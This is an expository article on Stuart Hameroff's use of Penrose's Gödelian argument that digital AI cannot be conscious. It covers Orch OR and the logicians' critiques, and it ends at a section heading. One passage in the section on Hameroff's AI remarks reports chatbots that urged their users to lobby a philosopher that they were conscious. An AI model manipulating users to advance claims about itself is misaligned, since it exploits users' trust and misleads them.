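# Stuart Hameroff's use of Penrose's Gödel argument against AI consciousness

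## Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Stuart Hameroff is an American anesthesiologist. He and the British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose devised Orch OR, a theory that quantum events inside the brain's cells produce consciousness. Hameroff concludes that digital computers, and therefore any AI that runs on one, cannot be conscious. Part of his case is Penrose's argument that human understanding cannot be a computation, which Penrose bases on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Hameroff leaves the logic to Penrose. In their joint reply to the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland, who had attacked the theory, Penrose answered on logic and physics and Hameroff on biology.

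### Formal systems and Turing machines

Around 1900, mathematicians found that loose reasoning about infinite sets led to contradictions. Bertrand Russell, David Hilbert and others responded by writing down formal systems. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules from which anyone can derive theorems mechanically, without knowing what the symbols mean. It is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its negation. It is sound if all its theorems are true, which in arithmetic is a stronger condition than consistency. Penrose (1990) recounts that the hope was for a consistent system that would also be complete, with a proof for every truth in its area of mathematics.

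In the 1930s Alan Turing precisely defined the idea of a mechanical procedure. He described an idealized device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape of unlimited length. A finite list of instructions determines what it does next, based on the symbol it is reading and its current internal state. It runs forever unless it reaches an instruction to halt. A task is computable if some Turing machine can carry it out. Given enough time and tape, a Turing machine can carry out any computation that a digital computer can.

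Some well-defined tasks are non-computable. Turing proved that no single procedure can decide, for every computation, whether it will halt. Yuri Matiyasevich later completed a proof that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. A process can be non-computable without being random or vague. *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients* (Penrose, 1996) illustrates this with a toy universe whose evolution depends on whether such equations have solutions. Its future would be mathematically fixed, but no computer could work it out.

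Gödel's theorem about proofs bears on computers because formal systems and Turing machines are closely related. For any formal system, there is an algorithm that lists exactly its theorems, and from any algorithm that generates mathematical statements, one can build a formal system with those statements as theorems.

### What Gödel proved

In 1931 Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system F strong enough for basic arithmetic, a statement of arithmetic that is true but has no proof in F. This statement is now called the Gödel sentence of F, or G(F). Gödel gave every formula and proof a code number, so that claims about provability became claims about whole numbers. G(F) is equivalent to the claim that no number is the code of a proof of G(F) in F.

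Suppose F contained a proof of G(F). The proof would have a code number, and checking that number is routine arithmetic of the kind F covers. So F would also contain a proof that G(F) is provable, which amounts to the negation of G(F), and F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G(F). This is what G(F) amounts to, so G(F) is true.

The Stanford logician Solomon Feferman explains in his review, *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, that G(F) is equivalent to the statement that F is consistent, so a person with good grounds for one has good grounds for the other. He also gives an example of a system that is consistent but not sound, formed by adding to the usual axioms of arithmetic the negation of their own Gödel sentence. The new axiom is false but doesn't lead to a contradiction.

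### From Lucas to *The Emperor's New Mind*

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines, in a paper that he read to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959 and published two years later as *Minds, Machines and Goedel*. Lucas (1961) argued that any machine has a definite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions, which can be written down as the rules and axioms of a formal system. The system's theorems are the statements that the machine can produce as true. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, its system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce but which a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see to be true. Adding the missing sentence results in a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. A machine with a built-in rule for adding Gödel sentences one after another also has a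 Gödel sentence that it cannot produce. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first specifies a machine and the opponent always has an answer. He thought that a single truth that the mind can reach and the machine cannot was enough to show that the two are not the same, though he did not claim that minds are better than machines overall.

Penrose learned about Gödel's theorem in logic lectures as a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952–53. In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) recalls that his views until then were probably close to "strong AI", the position that a mind is just the running of a suitable program. The proof impressed him because it shows that anyone who trusts a set of rules must also trust a statement that those rules cannot prove.

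Penrose published this argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In his summary of the book, he credits Lucas with the essential step but says it does not produce a contradiction. If a mathematician's thinking follows some system F, the mathematician cannot know what F is, let alone that it is valid, and so cannot write down the Gödel sentence G(F) and assert it.

Penrose tried to close this gap by treating mathematics as a shared activity. A correct proof that convinces one mathematician will convince any other who fully understands it. If mathematicians all follow algorithms, then those algorithms must be equivalent in judging truth to one common algorithm. Mathematicians could never recognize that algorithm as theirs, because they would then construct its Gödel sentence, accept it, and so go beyond the algorithm. It would have to be so complicated or obscure that nobody could ever know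 it to be valid. Penrose regards this as absurd. He says mathematicians accept a result because they can in principle break its proof into simple and obvious steps, and they do not defer to rules they could never understand.

Lucas (2003), in *The Gödelian Argument*, writes that his own version of the argument uses Gödel's theorem and concerns a single, reasonably numerate individual, whereas Penrose's uses Turing's theorem and concerns the worldwide activity of all mathematicians together.

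### The derivation in *Shadows of the Mind*

Penrose's second book on the subject, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), gives the argument step by step, entirely in terms of computations that halt or fail to halt. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) distinguishes two arguments in the book, of which this is the first.

All the computations that act on a single whole number can be put in a numbered list. C_q(n) is the q-th computation on the list, applied to the number n. One computation might start at n, keep adding 2, and halt on reaching an odd number. It halts at once if n is odd. If n is even, it runs forever, and a person can see this without running it.

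Suppose that a procedure A captures all the methods mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never halts. Given two numbers, q and n, A halts if it has established that C_q(n) never halts. If A cannot settle a case, it runs forever. Suppose also that A is itself a computation and that it is sound, meaning that A(q,n) halts only if C_q(n) does not.

1. Because A is sound, if A(q,n) halts, then C_q(n) does not halt.
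2. This holds for all values of q and n, so let q equal n. If A(n,n) halts, then C_n(n) does not halt.
3. A(n,n) is now a computation that depends on only one number. The list contains every such computation, so A(n,n) is on it somewhere, say in place k. For every n, then, A(n,n) is the same computation as C_k(n).
4. Let n equal k. A(k,k) is the same computation as C_k(k).
5. Put k for n in step 2: if A(k,k) halts, then C_k(k) does not halt. By step 4 these are one computation, so if C_k(k) halts, then C_k(k) does not halt.
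6. Therefore C_k(k) does not halt.
7. A(k,k), being the same computation, does not halt either. So A never delivers the verdict that C_k(k) runs forever, although C_k(k) does run forever.

Step 3 requires A to be a computation, since otherwise A(n,n) would not be on the list. Step 1 assumes that A is sound, and every later step depends on that assumption. A person who knows that A is sound can follow the seven steps and conclude that C_k(k) never halts, which A cannot establish. A person who does not know this can conclude only that if A is sound, then C_k(k) never halts.

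Critics of Penrose's wider argument can accept the mathematics up to this point. Feferman, one such critic, finds no fault with Penrose's formulation and identifies it as a variant of Turing's proof about halting. He also notes, crediting Hilbert, that for claims that a computation never halts, consistency is equivalent to soundness. If the computation did halt, a system with basic arithmetic could prove this by writing out the run, so if it also proved that the computation never halts, it would be inconsistent.

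One could program a computer to go through the same seven steps, as Penrose says in the book. Finding k, given A, is purely mechanical. But A was supposed to contain every method that mathematicians have, so if it lacked this one, it was the wrong procedure to consider. Adding the method produces a larger procedure with a new k of its own.

### What Penrose concludes

The immediate conclusion, which Penrose labels G, is that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm in order to ascertain mathematical truth". G rules out only an algorithm that mathematicians can know to be sound. They could still be using an unsound algorithm, or a sound one whose soundness nobody could ever recognize. Penrose grants that both are logically possible, as is a variant in which people know the algorithm but not the part it plays in their thinking. To get from G to the claim that understanding is not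 a computation at all, he has to argue that none of these possibilities is believable.

The easiest objection seems to be that A is unsound, because mathematicians make mistakes. Penrose replies that A represents what mathematicians can establish in principle, not everything they have written down. In *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1995), a firm opponent, quotes this distinction from *Shadows*, where Penrose sets aside individual "slips" and correctable errors and counts only conclusions that mathematicians hold to be "unassailable".

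People can correct mathematical errors because there is a standard of correctness to judge them by. Someone who writes that 7 times 8 is 54 can be shown the mistake, and so can a mathematician who publishes a faulty proof, though that takes more time and effort. Penrose is interested in how mathematicians grasp this standard. He asks how, if they were entirely computational, they could have access to an ideal that no computation captures and get closer to it by correcting themselves. He thinks it would be reckless for a scientist to reply that mathematical reasoning is unsound even as an ideal, because so much of science depends on mathematics. His argument requires only claims that a particular computation never halts, so it doesn't depend on agreement about murkier questions, such as which very large infinite sets exist.

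The remaining possibility is that mathematicians use a sound algorithm that nobody can know to be sound. Penrose objected in his first book that such an algorithm makes nonsense of what mathematicians think they are doing. He also asks where it could have come from. It would have to deal correctly with questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and no such question affected our remote ancestors' survival. Natural selection could have favored a general ability to understand, with higher mathematics as a by-product, but he finds it very hard to believe that it produced such a sophisticated, specialized algorithm.

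Engineers might build one instead, perhaps through a learning process whose result is too complicated for anyone to read. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had made a related point, that human thinking relies on loosely organized procedures that improve with experience. Penrose claims that the Gödel argument covers these cases too, because the learning procedures are themselves computations that their designers know. He argues that one could in principle use them to construct the formal system that corresponds to the robot's settled mathematical beliefs, and then apply Gödel's theorem to that system.

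After eliminating the alternatives, or at least making them look far-fetched, Penrose concludes that understanding is something other than computation. He uses "understanding" to mean consciously seeing that a mathematical statement is true, and he calls this "seeing" "the very essence of consciousness". He chose mathematics because non-computability can be made precise there, but he believes the same non-computable ingredient is present in all conscious thinking, including that of at least some animals.

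Penrose's claim is stronger than the better-known one made by the philosopher John Searle, who accepted that a computer could in principle simulate a brain but denied that the simulation would have a mind. Penrose denies that a proper simulation is possible. He thinks computation cannot fully reproduce even the outward behavior of a conscious being, so a computer's answers to sufficiently searching questions would eventually distinguish it from one.

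Penrose also holds that minds depend on physical brains, so if conscious thought is non-computable, some physical process must be too. He finds no such process in existing theory and looks for it in the transition from the quantum scale to the scale of everyday objects, where he expects a new theory to replace the randomness in present-day accounts of measurement. He suggested that this process might occur in the brain's microtubules, which are hollow protein tubes inside cells, and pointed to research on them by Hameroff and his colleagues at the University of Arizona.

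## How Hameroff uses the argument and what he says about AI

When Hameroff began that research, he regarded microtubules as computers. In the 1980s he disagreed with AI researchers about how much computing the brain does, not about whether computing could produce a mind.

### From capacity to principle

In the memoir *Consciousness, Microtubules, & ‘Orch OR’*, Hameroff (2014) traces the idea to the early 1970s. As a medical student in a cancer laboratory, he watched microtubules pull chromosomes apart in dividing cells and wondered what guided their movements. The wall of a microtubule is a regular lattice of the protein tubulin. The lattice reminded him of computer switching circuits, with each tubulin perhaps holding one bit. He also learned that neurons are full of microtubules. In the 1980s he and several engineers and physicists modeled microtubules as cellular automata, grids of units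 that update their states in regular time steps according to their neighbors' states. In these models, patterns of tubulin states could compute and learn.

AI researchers were then estimating the brain's capacity by counting neurons and synapses:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 synapses per neuron × 10^2 signals per second = 10^16 operations per second

A computer that reached this speed, they told him, would do whatever brains do, including being conscious. In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Tam Hunt, in *Stuart Hameroff on Pleasure, Evolution, Microtubules and Consciousness*, Hameroff guessed that the figure came from Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*. His own estimate started from tubulins:

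10^9 tubulins per neuron × 10^7 switches per second = 10^16 operations per second in one neuron

With 10^11 neurons, that makes 10^27 for the brain. If computing power doubled every two years, it would take about 73 years to make up the difference. The estimate is an upper limit because it counts every tubulin as a working switch. Hameroff supported it by pointing to the paramecium, a single cell that swims, learns, and finds food and mates without any synapses. He told the AI researchers, "Simulate a paramecium before worrying about a brain!" and says he has been unpopular with them ever since.

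This objection was about capacity, so a big enough machine would have overcome it. Hameroff's book *Ultimate Computing* (1987) even closed with a vision of people preserving their consciousness by downloading it into large arrays of microtubules, according to the biography accompanying Danaylov's interview in *Dr. Stuart Hameroff* (2013).

Someone then asked Hameroff how computation in microtubules, if he was right about it, would explain feelings, love or pain. He had no answer. AI researchers faced the same problem, because neither 10^16 nor 10^27 operations per second explains why any of those operations should feel like something. The philosopher David Chalmers later named this the "hard problem" of consciousness. The person who had asked the question told Hameroff to read *The Emperor's New Mind*.

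Hameroff found in Penrose's work "a slap in the face to AI" and a proposal for what consciousness is, if not computation. Penrose had a physical mechanism but no place in the brain for it to operate. Hameroff had a candidate in microtubules and needed a mechanism, so he wrote to Penrose, and they met in Oxford in autumn 1992. Two decades later, *Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014), a long review of their theory, described the purely computational microtubule models of the 1980s as a "reductionist dead-end".

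### What he takes from Gödel

In their review, Hameroff and Penrose list five features of consciousness that computation among neurons leaves unexplained: the hard problem, the binding of separate sensations into one experience, the precise synchrony of distant brain regions, "non-computability" together with causal agency, and the clever behavior of single cells. On non-computability, they credit Penrose with using Gödel's theorem to show that no computational system can capture understanding. They add that if an algorithm determines every thought, there seems to be no room for free will.

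That addition does not follow from Gödel's theorem. Penrose's toy universe is non-computable, but its future is fixed, so it allows no more free choice than a computable one.

Hameroff simplifies the theorem a good deal when he explains it. He told Hunt that mathematical theorems "cannot prove themselves" and that a mathematician has to judge whether they are correct. He gave nearly the same account to the neuroscientist David Eagleman (2025) in *Is consciousness related to quantum physics?*, a podcast episode with separate interviews of Hameroff and Penrose. Gödel's result is narrower and concerns only each formal system's Gödel sentence.

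In the interview with Hunt, Hameroff says conscious understanding needs something outside "the classical system of the brain", and therefore perhaps quantum physics. But the system in Gödel's theorem is a formal system, while the brain's "classical system" is whatever in it obeys pre-quantum physics. Penrose connects the two. He told Eagleman that he searched the known laws of physics for something no computer could reproduce. He ruled out Newton's mechanics, Einstein's relativity and the basic equation of quantum mechanics because a computer can reproduce them all. That left the moment when a quantum system settles into one definite state, but a purely random outcome wouldn't qualify either, since a computer can imitate randomness.

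Hameroff also likened Penrose's argument to Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person uses a rulebook to respond to Chinese symbols without understanding them. The comparison omits that Searle and Penrose disagree over whether a computer could reproduce a conscious being's outward behavior.

### Objective reduction

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more states, such as being in one place and being in another. But when someone measures its position, they find it in only one place. Standard theory has an equation for how the superposition evolves and a separate rule for measurement, under which one randomly selected outcome replaces the superposition. Physicists disagree about what causes this change, and some early quantum physicists thought a conscious observer causes it.

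Penrose reverses this. In his proposal, objective reduction or OR, superpositions collapse by themselves, and the collapse brings about the experience. Mass curves space-time, so an object in two places at once involves two slightly different curvatures at once. Penrose considers this unstable. The superposition lasts on average for a time

τ ≈ ħ/E_G

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E_G measures how far the two arrangements of mass differ gravitationally. If they are identical copies of an object, E_G is the energy that it would take to move one copy from the position of the other to its own, against the gravity between them. The time τ works like the half-life of a radioactive atom: it is an average, and individual collapses come earlier or later at random.

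A superposition collapses faster when the masses and their separation are larger. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that an isolated electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years or more. A 10-kilogram cat's superposition of alive and dead, if someone could create one, would collapse in less than 10^-43 seconds.

Hameroff and Penrose first applied the formula to the brain in 1994, on a trip to the Grand Canyon after a conference in Tucson. Hameroff's memoir gives their numbers:

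1. They set τ at 25 milliseconds, one cycle of the 40-per-second brain rhythm that many researchers associate with consciousness.
2. The formula then fixes the energy. Dividing ħ, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, by 0.025 seconds gives an E_G of about 4 × 10^-33 joules.
3. To find how many tubulins this takes, they compared three ways in which a protein might separate from itself: as a whole, at the level of its atomic nuclei, or at the level of the protons and neutrons inside the nuclei. Separation of the nuclei gave the largest energy, and on that basis the threshold required about 2 × 10^10 tubulins.
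4. A neuron has about 10^9 tubulins. Penrose noted that only about 0.1 percent of a superconductor's components are in quantum states. If the same fraction holds for tubulins, each neuron contributes 10^6 of them, and one conscious event needs about 20,000 neurons.

Hameroff was pleased that the result agreed with other scientists' estimates that consciousness requires assemblies of tens to hundreds of thousands of neurons. The agreement is weak evidence because it depends on a fraction borrowed from superconductors. Without that fraction, the calculation gives 20 neurons, the figure Hameroff gave Hunt in 2025 and called "pretty tiny".

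The 25 milliseconds was also a problem, because contact with warm surroundings destroys superpositions quickly. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would survive only about 10^-13 seconds. Hameroff and two colleagues replied that Tegmark had analyzed the wrong kind of superposition, but their own figure of 10^-4 seconds was still too short.

By 2014 Hameroff and Penrose had moved to much faster events, around 10 million per second. They drew on work by Anirban Bandyopadhyay, a researcher in Japan who reports electrical resonances in microtubules at such frequencies. A superposition now had to last only 10^-7 seconds. A shorter time requires more energy and so more tubulins, up to about 10^15 by Hameroff's estimate, or all those in a million neurons. To explain the brain's slower rhythms, they suggested that vibrations at slightly different frequencies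 interfere, just as two musical notes slightly out of tune produce a slow beat. Vibrations at 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 cycles per second would beat 40 times a second.

On this theory, collapses by objective reduction (OR) happen everywhere, even in a chair, and each comes with a brief experience. These experiences are usually random and disconnected, so they don't make a conscious mind. Hameroff compares them to the noise of an orchestra tuning up. He holds that in the brain, synaptic inputs and memory organize the superpositions in microtubules before they collapse, producing conscious experience, which he compares to music. This organization is the "orchestrated" in orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR.

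### Platonic values

Nothing in the mechanism so far is non-computable, since the formula is simple arithmetic and gives only the average time until a collapse. Non-computability is supposed to enter in the selection of the state that survives. Standard theory treats this selection as random, but Penrose suggested that it is subject to what Hameroff's memoir calls "noncomputable Platonic values" in the geometry of space-time. "Platonic" refers to Plato's view that mathematical truths and other ideals exist independently of anyone's thinking about them. If such truths can influence a collapse in the brain, a mathematician could grasp something that no algorithm can produce.

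Hameroff told Hunt that the selection is "neither random nor algorithmic". He reads much more into it than Penrose does, comparing it to divine guidance or the way of the Tao, though he acknowledges that Penrose avoids such language.

This is the least developed part of the theory. Neither the memoir nor the review has an equation for how Platonic values favor one outcome over another. Hameroff and Penrose say any such influence would be hard to observe because in most collapses the surroundings are part of the superposition and add randomness, which would completely mask a non-random influence. Only a system that stays isolated until it reaches the threshold could reveal it, so the theory depends on microtubules providing that isolation.

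### The argument in premises

Hameroff makes his case against conscious AI in pieces, across papers and interviews. The reconstruction below gives the version that starts from Gödel. The wording and order of the premises are not his.

1. Human understanding is non-computable.
2. Understanding depends on physical processes in the brain, so at least one of these is non-computable.
3. The only physical process that could be non-computable is objective reduction.
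4. All consciousness, including simple feeling, consists of orchestrated objective reductions.
5. A digital computer carries out only computable operations and makes no use of orchestrated objective reduction.
6. Therefore no digital computer, and no AI that runs on one, can be conscious.

Premises 1 to 3 are Penrose's. Premise 4 is the central claim of Orch OR, and it extends the argument from understanding to feeling. Gödel's theorem is irrelevant to that step. Microtubules are not in the list because they matter only as the place where brains are supposed to do what premise 4 describes, and a machine might do it with something else.

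### What he says about AI

In his public statements on AI, Hameroff usually relies on grounds other than the Gödel argument. Danaylov published an interview with him in September 2013, titled "Consciousness is More than Computation!", and highlighted his remark that treating a neuron as a bit, on or off, is "a tremendous insult to neurons". Hameroff said much the same in both 2025 interviews, again citing the paramecium. This is his objection from the 1980s. It implies that a faithful simulation of a brain would have to be enormous, but not that a simulation could never be conscious.

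In October 2024, Hameroff appeared on the podcast Eye on AI. According to the episode notes, *Stuart Hameroff* (2024), he holds that conscious experience requires quantum processes and cannot come from computation alone. In *Research Overview*, on his university web page, he describes consciousness as "more like music than computation".

By 2025 his main argument was about materials. "I doubt silicon can ever be conscious", he told Hunt in April, arguing that consciousness needs quantum effects and that silicon is not organic carbon. In an episode released that June, Eagleman asked whether present-day AI could be conscious, and Hameroff said it could not be on today's silicon-based computers. In both interviews he was responding partly to Chalmers, who by Hameroff's account had come to consider conscious AI inevitable and had asked him how silicon and carbon fundamentally differ. Hameroff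 answered that the brain contains organic carbon with aromatic rings, not just carbon.

An aromatic ring is a ring of atoms, as in benzene, whose electrons spread out into a shared cloud. Tubulin contains many such rings in oily pockets that keep water out. Anesthetic gases bind in such pockets without forming chemical bonds. Weak attractions between electron clouds hold them there, and physicists explain these attractions by quantum mechanics. Anesthetics remove consciousness while much other brain activity continues. Hameroff infers that consciousness must be a quantum process and that it takes place in aromatic rings.

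The inference is hasty, because a drug that binds through a quantum force could still work by blocking an ordinary biological mechanism, and quantum mechanics underlies all chemical binding. The transistors in silicon chips also depend on quantum effects, as Eagleman mentions in the same episode. Hameroff must mean superpositions that last long enough to reach Penrose's threshold. But engineers already maintain superpositions in quantum computers built from superconducting circuits, which contain no aromatic rings.

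Penrose used a different criterion when Eagleman asked him the same question. He said that AI is not conscious and that adding more elements to computers won't make it so. He doubted that quantum computers of the usual kind would be conscious either, because they do not actively use the collapse as part of how they work. His answer follows from premises 3 to 5 and does not depend on carbon.

Hameroff gave Hunt another reason, about feeling and motivation. He used to think philosophical zombies were possible, meaning beings that behave exactly as people do but have no experience. His zombies would have normal synapses but no quantum activity in their microtubules. The 2014 review still allowed that humans "could have evolved as full-time non-conscious" zombies. He changed his mind while working on the origin of life, where he now argues that primitive feelings came first and that early organisms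 formed and evolved in pursuit of pleasure. He asked what would motivate anyone to do anything without feelings.

This is hard to reconcile with his other remarks about AI. If behavior like ours requires feeling, then an AI that behaved like us would presumably have feelings. Yet Hameroff expects language models to pass versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, and says this will not show that they are conscious. He could reply that a short conversation tests only a small part of human behavior. But he also conceded that zombies might simply be programmed, adding that it "seems like a lot of trouble". Engineers produce a machine's behavior by programming and training it, so his concession covers an AI that behaves like us without feeling anything.

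In both 2025 interviews, Gödel's theorem came up only when Hameroff recounted how he had discovered Penrose. He did not mention it when asked about AI. The theorem seems to be why he first went looking for a quantum process, and the reasons he gives for thinking computers don't have one are carbon and feeling.

Hameroff was less sure when Hunt described chatbots that had urged their users to contact a philosopher and convince her that the chatbots were conscious. He suspected a hoax, then said several times that he didn't know. He is not particularly afraid that AI will rebel and worries more about the wealthy people behind it. He thinks they will promote AI as conscious so that the public lets it run governments and banks. He also pointed out that AI can do a lot of damage whether or not it is conscious.

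He does not entirely rule out conscious machines. He told Hunt that neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's wiring or electrical fields, are a step in the right direction but still far from the biology. He considers connecting a robot to a quantum computer over the internet, as one company was doing, another step, but he does not think it makes a quantum robot. He is most hopeful about computers in which organic molecules with aromatic rings assemble themselves and oscillate together. He says Bandyopadhyay has begun to develop these. If people start building quantum computers out of these materials, he said, "then maybe" the machines could be conscious.

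## The logicians' objections and Penrose's replies

Penrose's seven steps yield only a conditional for anyone who does not know that procedure A is sound. Much of the dispute among logicians and philosophers is therefore about whether mathematicians can know that their own reasoning is sound.

### What F can prove about itself

Gödel's theorem is also conditional. It shows that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. To assert G(F) itself, a person must know that F is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* traces this objection to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who made it in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper came out.

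Chalmers considers what would happen if a sound system F captured a person's reasoning. F could prove that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, because Gödel's reasoning can be carried out inside F. But F could not prove G(F) or its own consistency. The person would follow and accept Gödel's proof but be unable to say whether F is consistent. Chalmers sees nothing paradoxical in this, because F may be as complex as a brain, and there is no reason to think people can check the consistency of every system they are shown.

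*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to digital consciousness, presents the Penrose–Lucas argument as starting from the fact that people know many systems are consistent. But the argument needs people to know this about the system that captures their own reasoning, whose consistency may be far harder to judge.

Consistency can be hard to establish even for a system that fits on a page. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), the Harvard philosopher Peter Koellner adds the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, to the standard axioms of arithmetic. The resulting system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis was an open problem when Koellner wrote, so nobody knew whether the system was consistent.

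Perhaps people could learn indirectly that F is sound, by knowing that they themselves are sound and that F captures their reasoning. Chalmers replies that they cannot know the second of these by introspection. Neuroscientists might discover F one day, but they would rely on observations, which go beyond what F can prove on its own. People whose reasoning F captures could learn that F is consistent with such outside help, without contradiction.

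Penrose argues in *Shadows* that people could inspect F directly. They would see that its axioms are true and its rules valid, since mathematicians would hardly rely on rules that they find "fundamentally dubious". Chalmers answers that F could be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no, rather than a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can always find axioms and rules that give the same answers, but those rules might be as hard to understand as the brain itself.

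Penrose (1996) concedes that this is logically possible. Gödel could not rule out a machine that proves exactly what human mathematicians can prove, and he thought people might even find one without being able to see that it is sound. Penrose calls such a machine far-fetched, repeating his doubts that evolution or engineers could have produced it. He also complains that critics keep asking how Roger Penrose could know his personal algorithm, when he means the methods that mathematicians share and explain to one another, which he thinks must be knowable.

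This falls short of a proof. Mathematicians can explain every step of an argument to one another without knowing what happens in their brains when a step seems obvious. Knowing how engineers trained a machine is also different from knowing that its conclusions are sound.

### Errors and contradictions

Gödel's theorem sets no limit on what an inconsistent system can prove, and some critics of Penrose doubt that human reasoning is consistent. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, noted that people sometimes believe false ideas and saw no reason why their mathematical understanding must be consistent. The logician Geoffrey LaForte wrote a critique of Penrose with Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford. According to the online article *Penrose–Lucas argument*, LaForte thinks that brains probably run inconsistent algorithms, and he offers alleged contradictions in Penrose's own writings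 as examples. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, yet people don't believe everything. LaForte therefore suggests that brains use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement.

Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their errors. McDermott had cited Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-color theorem and Gottlob Frege's inconsistent foundation for set theory, both of which Penrose considers correctable. Kempe's attempt supplied an important ingredient of the proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976.

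Frege's case is harder for Penrose to explain than this suggests. The contradiction followed from one of Frege's basic laws, and he learned of it only when Russell wrote to him in 1902. Mathematicians corrected the error only afterwards, but Penrose's argument requires them to know in advance that their unassailable beliefs contain no such error.

He also asks how mathematicians, if they were computers, could approach a non-computable ideal by correcting themselves. A simple program can do that. It starts by declaring that every computation on a list runs forever. It then runs them all, a few steps of each at a time, and withdraws a declaration whenever the computation halts. It eventually withdraws every false declaration and never withdraws a true one, so its verdict on each computation ends up correct. No program can decide all these cases, and this one doesn't either, because it cannot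 determine which of its remaining declarations are final. Mathematicians have proofs and so have much better grounds than this program, but the ability to correct errors is still not evidence of anything non-computable.

In a more elaborate reply, Penrose considers robots that occasionally make mistakes. He limits the discussion to a finite set of their assertions and argues that only a "conspiracy" could prevent every computational procedure from weeding out the errors. But for a finite set, some procedure must work, since a program could contain a list of the errors. The robots might still be unable to recognize which program that is.

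Chalmers has some sympathy with Penrose's idea that people are fundamentally sound, and he does not rely on human inconsistency. He thinks that treating unsoundness as the argument's only flaw would concede too much, because it would imply that no sound system could match human arithmetic and that people must be unsound to see that Gödel sentences are true.

*The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a sentence that the philosopher C. H. Whiteley wrote to put Lucas in the machine's position: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but if he is consistent, it is true and everyone else can say so. Critics later wrote similar sentences about Penrose, who objected that they resemble the paradoxical "This sentence is false". A Gödel sentence is a statement about whole numbers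 and doesn't mention anyone's beliefs or assertions. That is a fair defense of Lucas too, but Chalmers uses Gödel's own method to construct a similar sentence, which is a bigger problem for Penrose.

### "I am F"

*Shadows* contains a second argument, Penrose's answer to the objection that nobody could tell whether F is sound. It requires mathematicians only to trust themselves, without inspecting F. Penrose considers it the book's central new argument. Nine people commented on *Shadows* in the journal *Psyche*, and he was surprised that only Chalmers discussed it.

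"I am F" is short for the claim that F captures every method of proof that human beings could in principle use.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound. So, on this supposition, F is sound.
3. Add "I am F" to F as an extra axiom and call the result F′. On the supposition, the new axiom is true, and adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound. So F′ is sound.
4. A sound system is consistent, so the Gödel sentence G(F′) is true and F′ cannot prove it.
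5. But I have just reached G(F′) using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F. F′ has exactly these resources, so F′ can prove G(F′).
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning works for any other formal system.

Chalmers's version of the argument starts from "I know that I am F", so strictly it shows only that people could never discover which system they are. Penrose says that merely supposing "I am F" is enough and leads to a stronger conclusion.

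Chalmers finds none of the obvious flaws of earlier Gödelian arguments in this one. He thinks the problem is in step 2, where the reasoner relies on being sound. He adapts a result of the logician Martin Löb, which Daryl McCullough had suggested to him, to show that certainty about one's own consistency leads to a contradiction without any supposition about F.

Suppose a reasoner can do ordinary arithmetic and knows that it can draw simple logical conclusions. Suppose also that whenever it can assert something, it can assert that it believes it, and that it knows this about itself. Gödel's method then yields a sentence S that is equivalent to "I do not believe S". If the reasoner believed S, it would believe both that it believes S and that it doesn't, so its beliefs would be inconsistent. The reasoner can work this out for itself, so it knows that if its beliefs are consistent, it does not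 believe S, and S is therefore true. If it is also certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that S is true. It then believes S, which makes its beliefs inconsistent.

None of this depends on whether the reasoner is a computer. Chalmers concludes that Penrose's contradiction comes from assuming that people can know unassailably that they are sound, not from assuming that they are computers. People may still be sound, on his view, without being able to know it with that certainty.

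In his reply, Penrose argues that self-trust is safe if one limits what it covers. His argument needs only claims that a particular computation never halts. He imagines a reasoner that asserts all the true claims of this kind and nothing else. The reasoner can privately believe that it is always right without contradiction, because S is not a claim about halting and so the reasoner never asserts it. Similarly, mathematicians reason about sets of sets but avoid the set of all sets, which leads to paradox.

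This shows that a being could trust itself without contradiction, but not that human mathematicians have such a guarantee. Penrose's imaginary reasoner is also not a computer, since no computer can list all and only the true claims. The restriction creates a difficulty for the argument too, because its steps use "I am F" and "F is sound", which are not, at least as they stand, claims that some computation never halts. Penrose anticipates the worry about using "I am F" in a formal system and says that *Shadows* deals with it.

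Logicians have had difficulty making Penrose's new argument precise. Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that it seems to need notions of truth and knowability that apply to all statements without restriction, and that this makes its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions on these notions either invalidate the reasoning or introduce further presuppositions. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, shows that no consistent theory can express the argument straightforwardly. Stern constructs a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but finds the resulting argument intuitively implausible.

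### Gödel's disjunction

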